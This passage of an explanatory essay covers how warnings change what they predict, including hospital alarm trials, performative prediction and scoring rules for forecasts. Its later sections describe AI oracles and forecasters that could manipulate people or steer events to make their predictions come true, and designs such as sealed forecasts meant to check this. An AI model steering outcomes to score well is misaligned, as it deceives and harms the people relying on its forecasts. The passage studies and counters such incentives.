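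Du Plessis and colleagues want forecasters to test their methods on systems that tipped and on systems that did not, because a method that always predicts tipping can look good when tested only on systems that tipped. One score they recommend is the share of tipping systems the method flags, plus the share of safe systems it does not flag, minus 1. A method that flags every system scores 0. One that flags 80% of tipping systems and 30% of safe ones scores 0.5.

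The right alarm threshold depends on what people will do with the warning. If acting cost nothing, they should act without waiting for a forecast. For a reservoir whose alarms have a precision of 22%, switching to another supply is worthwhile if it costs less than about a fifth of the damage it would prevent. The warning must also come early enough for people to decide and for the action to work. In Peter Lake, the researchers had set the limits in advance and could stop adding nutrients at once. A district that needed a month to get its farmers to agree would have acted too late on the shorter warnings in the lake experiments.

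However, a deadline can make a delay look like prevention. If an action postpones a bloom from day 25 to day 40, the bloom will seem to have been prevented when a 30-day forecast is checked. Telling the two apart requires measuring past the deadline. The sensors in Peter Lake ran until 4 September, almost ten weeks after the fertilising stopped. They recorded a smaller chlorophyll peak in early August, but the large June peak did not return.

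## Hospital alarms: warnings computed but not shown

A hospital system can make the same kind of comparison as the lake experiments, but with tens of thousands of patients instead of a handful of lakes. Its software can compute a warning for every patient and show it to staff for only some. A silent alert is a warning that the software computes and stores but does not show to anyone who could act on it. The outcomes of patients with silent alerts show how often the predicted harm follows when nobody acts on the warning, which a self-defeating warning normally hides.

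### Why a useful alarm seems to lose accuracy

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes hypothetical software for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will drop too low within six hours. In tests on old records, its predictions are accurate. Once staff see the predictions, they give high-risk patients fluids and a steroid early. Fewer of those patients get worse, so the software appears to overestimate the risk.

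Suppose the software flags 100 patients and gives each a 40% risk. Without treatment, 40 would fall ill. If early treatment halves the risk, only 20 do, so the alarm appears to overstate the risk twofold and its measured precision drops from 40% to 20%. If treatment instead prevented nine cases in ten, only four patients would fall ill and the alarm would appear to overstate the risk tenfold. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the alarms with the most successful treatments may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

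Engineers often update such software with recent data, which can undo the benefit. After an update on those 100 patients, the software would put similar patients' risk at 20%. If the alarm sounds only above 30%, it would stay quiet for the next 100. Staff would not treat them early, and the number who fall ill would return to 40.

An alarm can also cause the outcome it predicts. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, software predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves a scarce machine that oxygenates the blood for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the transplant patients do not get it, and they die. After the software is updated with data on those deaths, it predicts 0%. Its record looks excellent because its prediction helped cause the deaths, just as the rumour in Merton's example caused the bank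 to fail.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how often staff followed the alarm's advice. If they usually did, accuracy may have fallen because the alerts prevented cases. The check is better at ruling out this explanation than at confirming it. If staff ignored nearly every alert, the alerts cannot have prevented much. But if staff followed the advice and gave a useless drug to 100 patients whose real risk was only 20%, the record would again show 40 predicted cases and 20 actual ones.

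### What a change in ranking can reveal

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in a simple setting, a change in accuracy can show whether an alarm has helped. The paper examined calibration and also discrimination, which is the ability to rank patients by risk and was measured by the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who fell ill had a higher predicted risk than a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

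The setting has only two groups of patients, one at higher predicted risk than the other. Before the hospital used the software, it treated either everyone or no one. Now it treats only the high-risk group. Care therefore changes for only one of the two groups. Because the mix of patients stays the same, any change in the AUC must come from that group's outcomes.

Suppose the hospital used to treat no one. If the new treatment helps, the high-risk group's outcomes move closer to the low-risk group's, which makes the patients harder to rank, so the AUC falls. If the treatment does harm, the gap widens and the AUC rises. The table shows this for 100 patients in each group, with 10 of the low-risk patients falling ill in every case.

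| Treatment of the high-risk group | High-risk patients who fall ill | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.70 |
| Halves the risk | 20 | 0.60 |
| Cuts the risk to 5% | 5 | 0.41 |
| Raises the risk to 60% | 60 | 0.77 |

When treatment cuts the risk to 5%, the software ranks patients less accurately than a coin toss would, although it has prevented illness in 35 of them.

A change in the AUC has the opposite meaning if the hospital used to treat everyone. With the software, it stops treating the low-risk group, so a rise in the AUC means those patients did better without treatment.

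A hospital can also reserve treatment for patients with a good outlook, and then a rising AUC can hide harm. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer, then decides to keep it for those the software predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest predicted survival, so they lose radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner as a result, and the software ranks patients by survival more accurately than before.

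The result on calibration is simpler. If software is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed how many patients fall ill. Suppose it gives a group a 40% risk, and 40 in 100 fell ill before the hospital used it. If 40 in 100 still fall ill afterwards, either their care did not change or the change made no difference. This is awkward for regulators because, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European plans for monitoring medical AI focus on whether its predictions stay accurate. The proof applies to the two-group setting. On a real ward, patients with the same score differ, so an alarm could help some and harm others while the average stayed at 40%.

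This does not always excuse a software company when its alarm becomes less accurate. Stable calibration implies that the alarm had no effect, but calibration can also be lost for reasons unrelated to the alarm. Software often performs worse in a new hospital because the patients or the record-keeping are different. If healthier patients began to arrive and the high-risk group's true risk dropped to 20%, the AUC would fall to 0.60, as it does when treatment halves the risk, but nobody would have benefited. Few hospitals meet the other assumption either, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others before any software arrives.

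Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this method for evaluating alarms that hospitals have already adopted without a proper trial. They advise against using it to judge new alarms. The best evidence, they argue, comes from randomly giving some caregivers access to the software and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### Replaying alerts over old records

Hospitals have a cheaper option, which is to run the software over records from before they had it. Nobody acted on the alerts in those records, so the outcomes are a fair test of the predictions. But they do not show how many illnesses the alarm would prevent, as Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, explain. Suppose the software would have flagged *N* patients who went on to fall ill. If treatment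 leaves a fraction *ρ* of the risk, the number of illnesses prevented is

(1 − *ρ*) × *N*

The alarm prevents all *N* cases if the treatment is perfect (*ρ* = 0) and none if it is useless (*ρ* = 1). The old records don't show *ρ*, because nobody gave the treatment that the alert would have prompted. They show only *N*, the most cases the alarm could prevent.

When treatment works better for some patients than for others, as it often does, the ceiling is not enough to choose between two alarms. Two alarms might each catch 100 of the same 200 cases, but if one catches mainly patients who are already too ill to save, it will do far less good.

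Old records are even harder to use when the software makes a new prediction every hour. If staff had responded to an alert at two o'clock, the patient's afternoon would have gone differently, so the old record can't be used to work out what the three o'clock reading would have been. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only each patient's first alert. They tried several counting methods on records from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider. With the alarm set to sound at a 4% risk, 14% of first alerts were followed by a deterioration at some point in the stay. When they counted every hourly alert, 7% were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours.

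They then built a simulation in which they could check a replay against a trial. Each "patient" was a point on a line. One force pushed it steadily to the right, and random gusts pushed it back and forth. Crossing a boundary counted as the bad outcome. An alert set off a single strong push to the left. The table compares the replay with simulated trials of 1,000 patients per group.

| Risk at which the alarm sounds | Precision in the replay | Ceiling on outcomes prevented | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
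|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 702 | 606 |
| 40% | 80% | 348 | 74 |
| 60% | 72% | 98 | 0 |
| 80% | 62% | 13 | 27 |

In the last row, the trial exceeded the ceiling because both figures are estimates subject to chance. In the first two rows, moving the alarm from 20% to 40% slightly improved its precision but cut the outcomes it prevented by almost nine-tenths. The later alarm identified patients in danger just as accurately, but by then many were deteriorating too fast for one intervention to stop the decline.

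### Measuring the forecast apart from the treatment

A hospital that shows some alerts and keeps others silent can answer two questions separately. Comparing the predicted risk with what happens to patients with silent alerts tests the forecast. Comparing those patients with the ones whose alerts staff saw tests the effect of acting. Suppose the software gives a 40% risk to 100 patients in each group:

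| Ill after a silent alert | Ill after a shown alert | Forecast | Effect of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | Accurate | Halves the risk |
| 20 | 20 | Twice too high | None |
| 40 | 40 | Accurate | None |
| 20 | 10 | Twice too high | Halves the risk |

Someone who sees only the shown alerts cannot tell an accurate alarm that halves the risk from an exaggerated one that achieves nothing, because 20 patients fall ill in both cases. Patients with silent alerts still get ordinary care, so comparing them with patients whose alerts were shown measures what the alarm adds to ordinary care, not what would happen without any care.

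Software could also state the two risks separately, for example 40% under ordinary care and 20% with early fluids. Treating the patient would not make this action-conditional forecast wrong. Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both favour such software. However, its makers would first have to estimate the 20% figure from a trial, or from records in which they can account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

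### A Dutch email that barely helped

An experiment at the UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, shows why the effect of acting on a warning should be tested separately. The agency had about 300,000 recipients and each month overpaid about 4% of them, mainly because they misreported other income on a form. In *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?*, Dees, de Leoni and colleagues (2019) trained software on more than 73,000 past cases to predict who would be overpaid next. In 2017 they tried it on 35,812 of the 86,850 people whose benefits the Amsterdam branch handled, and used the rest as a comparison group. The agency emailed advice about the form to the 6,747 people with a risk score above 80%.

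In the group where the agency used the software, 3.8% of people received an overpayment, versus 4.0% in the comparison group. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Yet the software was fairly good at ranking people. The 10% of people with the highest scores accounted for 19% of all overpayments, about twice what a random 10% would.

The software's scores were much too high to read as the risk of an overpayment in the coming month. About 6.5% of the people who opened the email had an overpayment the next month. Part of the gap arises because Dees and colleagues had trained the software to predict whether a person would ever have one while on benefits. The comparison group rules out the possibility that the email prevented the rest of the predicted overpayments, which an optimistic manager could otherwise have believed. If 80% of those 6,747 people had been heading for an overpayment,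 they alone would have given the whole test group a rate of about 15%, but the people who got no email had a rate of only 4.0%.

The email was the likelier weakness. About 2,700 people never opened it, and only 294 clicked on the links. Those 294 had the highest overpayment rate, at 10.9%, but the advice probably didn't cause it. Three-quarters of them had other income to report and half had already had an overpayment, so they were the most likely to need help. Agency staff had chosen the email because it was cheap and because, in their experience, support with the form prevented mistakes. Dees and colleagues concluded that they should have checked this belief against past records first.

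### Kaiser Permanente's staggered rollout

Hospital alerts can fail in the same way. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, describes hospital surveillance as a chain from collecting data to treating the patient, and its benefit may depend on the whole chain. Kaiser Permanente designed its alarm with this in mind. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software estimated every hour the risk that a patient would die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. If the risk was 8% or more, the software alerted a remote nurse, who reviewed the records and, if necessary, called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. Ward staff never saw the raw alerts, which spared them the frequent alarms that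 had led nurses elsewhere to ignore a similar score.

Kaiser switched the system on at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so the hospitals still waiting served as an untreated comparison group. Escobar and colleagues later used stored records to work out which patients at those hospitals would have set off an alert, since the software had not been running silently there. They recalculated the scores in the same way for hospitals that already had the system, to keep the comparison consistent.

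Patients reached the alert threshold in 43,949 hospital stays. Within 30 days, 15.8% of these patients had died at hospitals using the system, compared with 20.4% at hospitals not yet using it. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, Escobar and colleagues estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). They also estimated that it prevented about 520 deaths a year, with a range of 209 to 831. Patients who did not set off an alert fared no worse, so the study found no sign that the alerts had drawn nurses away from them.

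This is good evidence that the whole programme helped, but weaker evidence that the alerts did. Kaiser also trained staff and gave each hospital rapid-response nurses with no other patients to look after. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and they could not rule out a general change in hospital culture. The rollout order was also only partly random. Kaiser drew lots among the three hospitals with the most expected deaths and emergencies, and scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when its few installation teams were free.

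### Silent wards in random order

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested a sepsis alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alerts were silent in every ward for the first two months. The researchers then made them visible in five more wards every two months, in random order, until they were visible in all 45.

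*Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (Patient Safety Learning, 2024) reports that patients were significantly less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when alerts were visible. That result depends heavily on an adjustment for time. A reader's comment on the medical site Sensible Medicine gives the raw death rates as 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, and the adjusted risk as 15% lower with visible alerts. The trial began in October 2019, and most of the silent months came early and most of the visible months late. The pandemic arrived partway through, and some wards switched to treating COVID-19 patients. The adjustment is reasonable because some wards had silent alerts while others had visible ones in the middle of the trial, but readers still have to trust a statistical model to separate the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

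Running both arrangements side by side for the whole trial avoids most of this. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly divided 74 hospital units in the north-eastern United States into two groups of 37. The CONCERN software looks for signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping, because a nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check more often and write more down, sometimes long before the vital signs change. Every hour the software rated each patient in both groups green, yellow or red, but nurses and doctors saw the ratings in only one group.

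The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays over a year at each of two health systems. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% in units where staff saw the ratings and 0.95% in units where they did not, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

Unplanned transfers to intensive care, however, were 25% more common in the units that saw the ratings. That may well be how the alarm saved lives, since nurses and doctors who are warned can move a patient sooner. But the software's makers had trained it to treat such a transfer as a sign of deterioration, so the same warning could make a predicted death less likely and a predicted transfer more likely. Measuring the alarm's accuracy by how often patients with a red rating went to intensive care would have counted transfers prompted by the rating as correct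 predictions. At Kaiser, by contrast, patients were about 9% less likely to enter intensive care after an alert.

The extra transfers also make the fall in deaths harder to interpret. Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and later died there, the death apparently was not counted, and more such patients would have come from the units with ratings. This could explain some of the 36% fall, and a count of all deaths would show how much.

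### When hospitals may withhold a warning

If the CONCERN result is right, about 112 patients died because the ratings were kept hidden. The units without ratings had 265 deaths, and at the other units' death rate they would have had about 153. The main defence of such a trial is equipoise, medical researchers' term for real uncertainty beforehand about which group of patients will do better.

There were good reasons to be uncertain whether showing alerts helped patients. An earlier randomised trial by Marin Kollef and colleagues also showed alerts for some patients and hid them for others. Escobar and colleagues describe it as rigorous but much smaller than their own study. When staff could see the alerts, patients left hospital sooner but were no less likely to die. Sepsis guidelines strongly recommend that all hospitals screen for the condition, yet *The Effect of Early Warning Systems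 for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) describes the effect of screening on deaths as uncertain. Showing an alert can also do harm, by taking a nurse away from a sicker patient or sending someone to intensive care unnecessarily.

Researchers' uncertainty about whether an alert helps does not excuse giving patients less than ordinary care. In the CONCERN trial, every unit kept its hospital's usual rules for calling for help. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a London trial in which all 200 patients are to wear sensors, with alerts turned on for only half of them, while nurses still check everyone's vital signs every four to six hours. The London researchers ask each patient for consent. Ethics boards waived that requirement for CONCERN, so the patients who bore the risk had no say in it. A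 waiver is easier to defend when researchers randomise whole units, since one patient can hardly opt out of what every nurse on the ward sees.

Withholding an alarm is easiest to justify when it can't be provided to everyone at once. Kaiser's installation teams could not work in all 19 hospitals at the same time, so some patients were always going to wait. Randomizing the order of all the hospitals would have produced much stronger evidence without lengthening the average wait, although the teams would have had to travel back and forth across northern California.

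Silent alerts also have to go unread while they could still help, because a researcher who saw that a patient was about to die could not decently keep quiet. In the Saudi trial, the silent alerts stayed in the back end of the record system, out of the treating team's sight. Kaiser's researchers avoided the problem by reconstructing the alerts afterwards. Both arrangements were acceptable only because the alarms were unproven. No ethics board should let a hospital hide a lab result showing a dangerous potassium level, because doctors already know what it means and how to treat it.

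Success with one alarm does not make it wrong to test another. In *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) plan to introduce an AI system for predicting cardiac arrest at South Korean hospitals in stages and in random order. CONCERN's results leave real doubt about whether this system works, because they come from different software, different hospitals and a different response to the alert. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, a medical-AI company, which is another reason to randomize the order.

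Trials like these can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that patients and medical practice may have changed by the time the results appear. Sometimes a hospital can measure an alarm's effect without withholding any alerts. Stanford Hospital's system, described in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, scores patients from 0 to 100 and alerts the nurse and doctor when the score reaches 65. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is almost as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. If patients just above the threshold do better than patients just below it, the alert is the most likely reason. This comparison is informative only near the threshold, so it cannot show what the alert does for a patient who scores 90, who may need it most or may already be too ill for it to help.

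## Scoring forecasts that change what they predict

A hospital can keep some alerts silent and see what happens to those patients, but most public warnings reach everyone at once. Economists, and later computer scientists, have proposed other ways to make and score forecasts that people react to. They differ mainly in how many forecasts they need and what someone has to give up to use them.

### Can a public forecast still come true?

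In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish a reliable forecast of the economy, because people would react to it and so change the outcome. A corrected forecast that allowed for the reaction would only set off a new one. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, replied that a forecast can come true even though people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the argument simply.

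Suppose health officials announce that a town has a probability *p* of a disease outbreak. People take precautions in response, and the true probability becomes 0.8(1 − *p*). Announcing 80% lowers the risk to 16%. If the officials then announce 16%, people relax and the risk rises to 67%. But if they announce 44.4%, the risk is also 44.4%, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.444) = 0.444. This forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the risk after people respond to it.

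A self-consistent forecast always exists if the true risk changes smoothly with the announced one. After an announcement of 0%, the true risk can't be lower than the forecast, and after an announcement of 100%, it can't be higher. The two must therefore be equal for at least one forecast from 0% to 100%.

The philosopher Roger Buck took this to mean that forecasters can catch up with the public through a series of corrections. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called that a misunderstanding. Corrections converge on 44.4% in the outbreak example. But if people reacted more strongly, so that the true risk was 80% minus twice the announced figure (and never below zero), corrections would swing between 80% and 0% forever, although 26.7% would still be self-consistent.

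Now suppose that only the town council reacts, and only if the forecast is above 30%. Its action cuts the risk from 80% to 5%.

| Announced risk | True risk if residents react gradually | True risk if the council acts above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 80% |
| 30% | 56% | 80% |
| 31% | 55% | 5% |
| 44.4% | 44.4% | 5% |
| 80% | 16% | 5% |

In the council example, no announced forecast can be correct, because the true risk jumps from 80% to 5% without taking any value in between. Such jumps are common because organisations often use fixed cut-offs. Kaiser Permanente's hospital alarm had a cut-off of 8%, and Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose forecasts fall below a set level.

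A crowd usually reacts more smoothly than a council because its members have different cut-offs. If the risk fell steadily from 80% to 5% as the forecast rose from 25% to 35%, a forecast of about 31% would match the resulting risk. But raising the forecast by one percentage point would cut the true risk by 7.5 points, so the officials would need to know very precisely how the town would react.

They would also need to know how far people believed them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters may never find this out, even if a correct forecast exists. If residents in the first example reacted only half as strongly as the officials expected, announcing 44.4% would leave a risk of 62%. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and a correct forecast can then be possible even if forecasters don't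 know how far people believe them. This requires enough people to do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. It also takes time, so it helps little with a single warning.

Economists have disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version in principle. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

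### An accurate forecast can be a bad one

In the outbreak example, the accurate forecast leaves residents with a 44.4% risk. Announcing 80% would lower the risk to 16%, though the forecast would then be wrong by 64 points. Officials who care more about health than about their forecasting record therefore have a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice. They could instead say that the risk is 80% if nobody takes precautions, which would be true and might prompt the same precautions.

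Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if they expect a run, as in Merton's parable, and in this example forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The newspaper could announce any of them and be right, but its readers would much prefer 10%.

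Computer scientists call this subject performative prediction, a name introduced by Juan Perdomo and colleagues in 2020. In their model, the data depend on which forecasting software people are using. Software is stable if no alternative would make smaller errors on the data produced while that software is in use. It is optimal if switching to an alternative would not reduce errors, even after the data change in response to the switch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable software to an echo chamber, because the data it generates give no reason to doubt it, even if an alternative would make smaller errors once in use.

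If people react mildly enough to the forecast, engineers who keep retraining their software on fresh data will arrive at a stable version. With a cut-off like the council's, they may not, and the forecast can keep switching between 80% and 5%. Updating a hospital alarm on recent data can undo its benefit for the same reason.

Optimal software has a different problem because forecasters can reduce their errors by steering events as well as by learning about them. A common penalty for a probability forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If forecasts can't influence events, forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

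Oesterheld and colleagues proved that proper rules generally lose this property when forecasts influence events. In the outbreak example, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is about 46%, close to the resulting true risk of 43%. In the council example, the forecaster does best by announcing just over 30%, which gets the council to act but is far above the resulting risk of 5%. In the bank example, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, and the run then happens about 95% of the time. Under this penalty, a forecaster can do as well by guaranteeing a disaster as by preventing one, because both make the outcome predictable. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, which used simple made-up reactions to forecasts, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

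Perdomo returned to Morgenstern's problem and proved that software can always learn to make calibrated forecasts, however people react to them, even if their reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. The software needs no advance model of these reactions. It publishes a forecast, records the error, adjusts the next forecast, and finally picks at random among the forecasting rules it has used. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

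The random choice gets round the council's cut-off. Imagine 300 towns with identical councils. Officials tell 100 of them that the risk is 30% and the other 200 that it is 30.1%. The first 100 councils do nothing, and about 80 of their towns have outbreaks. The other 200 act, and about 10 of their towns do. That makes about 90 outbreaks in 300 towns, or 30%, almost exactly as forecast.

Yet announcing 30.1% everywhere would have led to only 15 outbreaks. The calibrated forecasts led to 75 more, without identifying which towns were in danger. Scoring the two announcements separately would reveal risks of 80% and 5%, but Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Perdomo makes the same criticism with an example where forecasts close to 50% are calibrated but explain none of the variation in outcomes, while announcing 0% or 100% would have left almost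 no error. Calibration is therefore a poor measure of a warning's value when the warning affects the outcome.

### Sealing one forecast in twenty

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. They worried that a very capable oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, could use its answers to manipulate people. In their design, the counterfactual oracle, a random draw occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automated system scores that answer after the outcome occurs. Answers that people read receive no score. The oracle therefore scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

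They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. As the network trained, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. This is the intended result, because the published forecasts predict what profits would have been if nobody had seen them.

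A warning should lead people to prevent what it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. Human forecasters could use the oracle's scoring method by writing down every forecast, letting a lottery choose one in twenty to seal so that nobody acts on them, and judging their record only on the sealed forecasts.

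The method reduces both evidence and safety. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 separate forecasts of a 40% risk, and a warning halves the risk for those who hear it. The table shows how precisely the sealed cases would measure the true risk, and how many more people would suffer harm because nobody warned them.

| Share of forecasts sealed | Forecasts scored | 95% margin of error | Extra harms |
|---|---|---|---|
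| 1 in 100 | 10 | ±30 points | 2 |
| 1 in 20 | 50 | ±14 points | 10 |
| 1 in 5 | 200 | ±7 points | 40 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | ±4 points | 100 |

If one forecast in twenty is sealed for scoring, the forecaster needs twenty times as many forecasts as someone who can score them all. A hospital system might make 1,000 forecasts in a few days, but a forecaster who made one a month would need 83 years. Rare harms require even more forecasts. If the risk were 1%, the 50 sealed forecasts out of 1,000 would probably include no harm, and it would take about 20,000 forecasts to see ten harms among the sealed ones.

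Sealing also has to be complete. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle could anticipate this and adjust its forecast for people's reaction to the second. Public warnings often have this problem because several experts warn of the same thing. Someone must also measure the outcome in the sealed cases. For example, a sealed answer about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors then test the treatment. Even then, as with silent alerts, the sealed cases show what happens without the warning, not what would happen if nobody acted.

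*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the sealing happens only inside the AI system's model of the world, so nobody has to go without a warning. But there are then no real sealed cases to score, so users have to trust the model, much as readers of the ozone simulation have to trust its chemistry.

### Forecasts for each action, and markets in them

An action-conditional forecast does not need to be kept secret, because it covers what will happen both with and without action. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a worldwide forecasting platform and recommend phrasing forecasts in the form "if no action is taken, then ...". They worry that the public would otherwise lose trust in the platform as people acted on its forecasts and made them fail. This wording protects good forecasts from unfair criticism, but it also protects bad ones, because if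 people always act, nobody finds out whether the forecast for inaction was right.

The same gap can make forecasters dishonest. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen under each possible action. The decision-maker picks the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70% and that the forecast for B is correct. The expert can profit only by correcting the forecast for A, but those bets count only if the manager hires A. So the expert has a reason to push B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires the worse developer and the expert profits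 from the bets on A.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had shown in 2010 that no scoring rule of the usual kind prevents such manipulation in a market if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best. The following year Chen and colleagues proved that full honesty requires every action to have some chance of being chosen. They also gave a rule that achieves it, which is to divide each forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken:

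score = ordinary score / probability of the chosen action

If a council acts 95% of the time and holds back 5% of the time, its forecasters' scores for holding back count twenty times as much as usual when it does hold back. On average, the forecasts for both choices then carry equal weight, so forecasters can't gain by steering the council.

This way of getting honest forecasts has two drawbacks for the council. If acting cuts the risk of an outbreak from 80% to 5%, holding back at random one time in twenty raises the average risk from 5% to 8.75%. Holding back less often would reduce this added risk, but the council would have to multiply the scores by more, and its largest possible payout to forecasters would grow without limit as holding back became rarer. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that forecasters' rewards would vary wildly.

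Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, doubts that people can commit to taking bad actions at random, and proposes making forecasters compete instead. Suppose one action gives a good result 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. The second action's result is easier to predict, so a lone forecaster can expect a better score if the decision-maker picks it. This gives the forecaster a reason to understate the first action's chance of success. Hudson would use two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. An easier prediction raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the choice, and the decision-maker can always take the better action. Small experiments with trained models supported this, and competition also removed manipulative behavior that models had already learned.

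Hudson's method is good for getting honest advice about what to do but weaker for testing a warning. It guarantees honesty only about the action that the decision-maker takes, and the main proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If the council always acts, nobody scores the claim that doing nothing carries an 80% risk. A rival who knew the claim was grossly exaggerated could sometimes profit by persuading the council to do nothing. In Hudson's basic version, this check works because the decision-maker believes whichever forecaster is more optimistic about each action. A government facing a possible catastrophe would be reckless to follow that rule. With two forecasters, it could average their forecasts instead, which Hudson shows also works under a standard assumption about preferences.

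### One warning or many

For a single public warning, these methods may encourage honesty but can do little to build a track record, because one outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Choosing the action at random can encourage honesty if the forecasters believe that a lottery really will decide. But few governments would let a lottery decide whether to evacuate a valley below a cracked dam.

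| Method | One public warning | Many similar forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent forecast | Possible if the forecaster knows how people will react | Forecasters can learn how people react |
| Random mix of forecasts | No, because it is right only on average | Calibrated, but possibly useless |
| Sealed forecasts | No, because sealing cancels the warning | Test what happens without the warning |
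| Action-conditional forecast | Yes, but the outcome tests only one half | Random choice of action tests both halves |
| Competing forecasters | Can encourage honesty about the chosen action | Give a record for chosen actions only |

For a one-off warning, the action-conditional forecast is the most practical choice, but judging it requires outside evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives the town an 80% risk of an outbreak without action and 5% with it, while a sceptic says 5% either way. The council acts and no outbreak follows. Both gave the same risk with action, so any fair rule must give them the same score.

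A neighbouring town that faces the same disease and does nothing about it can help decide between the forecaster's figures and the sceptic's. An outbreak there is sixteen times as likely on the forecaster's figures as on the sceptic's, and the absence of one is almost five times as likely on the sceptic's as on the forecaster's. As with Y2K, the forecaster should name such towns in advance.

If no such town exists, the forecaster can state the risk for several levels of action instead of two. The 1979 ozone report similarly tied a given loss of ozone to a given amount of chlorine. People rarely do everything or nothing, so it will usually be possible to test some part of such a forecast. This form would also suit warnings about AI, since organisations delegate to it by degrees. A sceptic who expects 5% at every level and a forecaster who expects 40% after half-hearted action would then disagree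 about a case that might happen.

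## AI alarms from GPT-2 to the PHP flaws of October 2026

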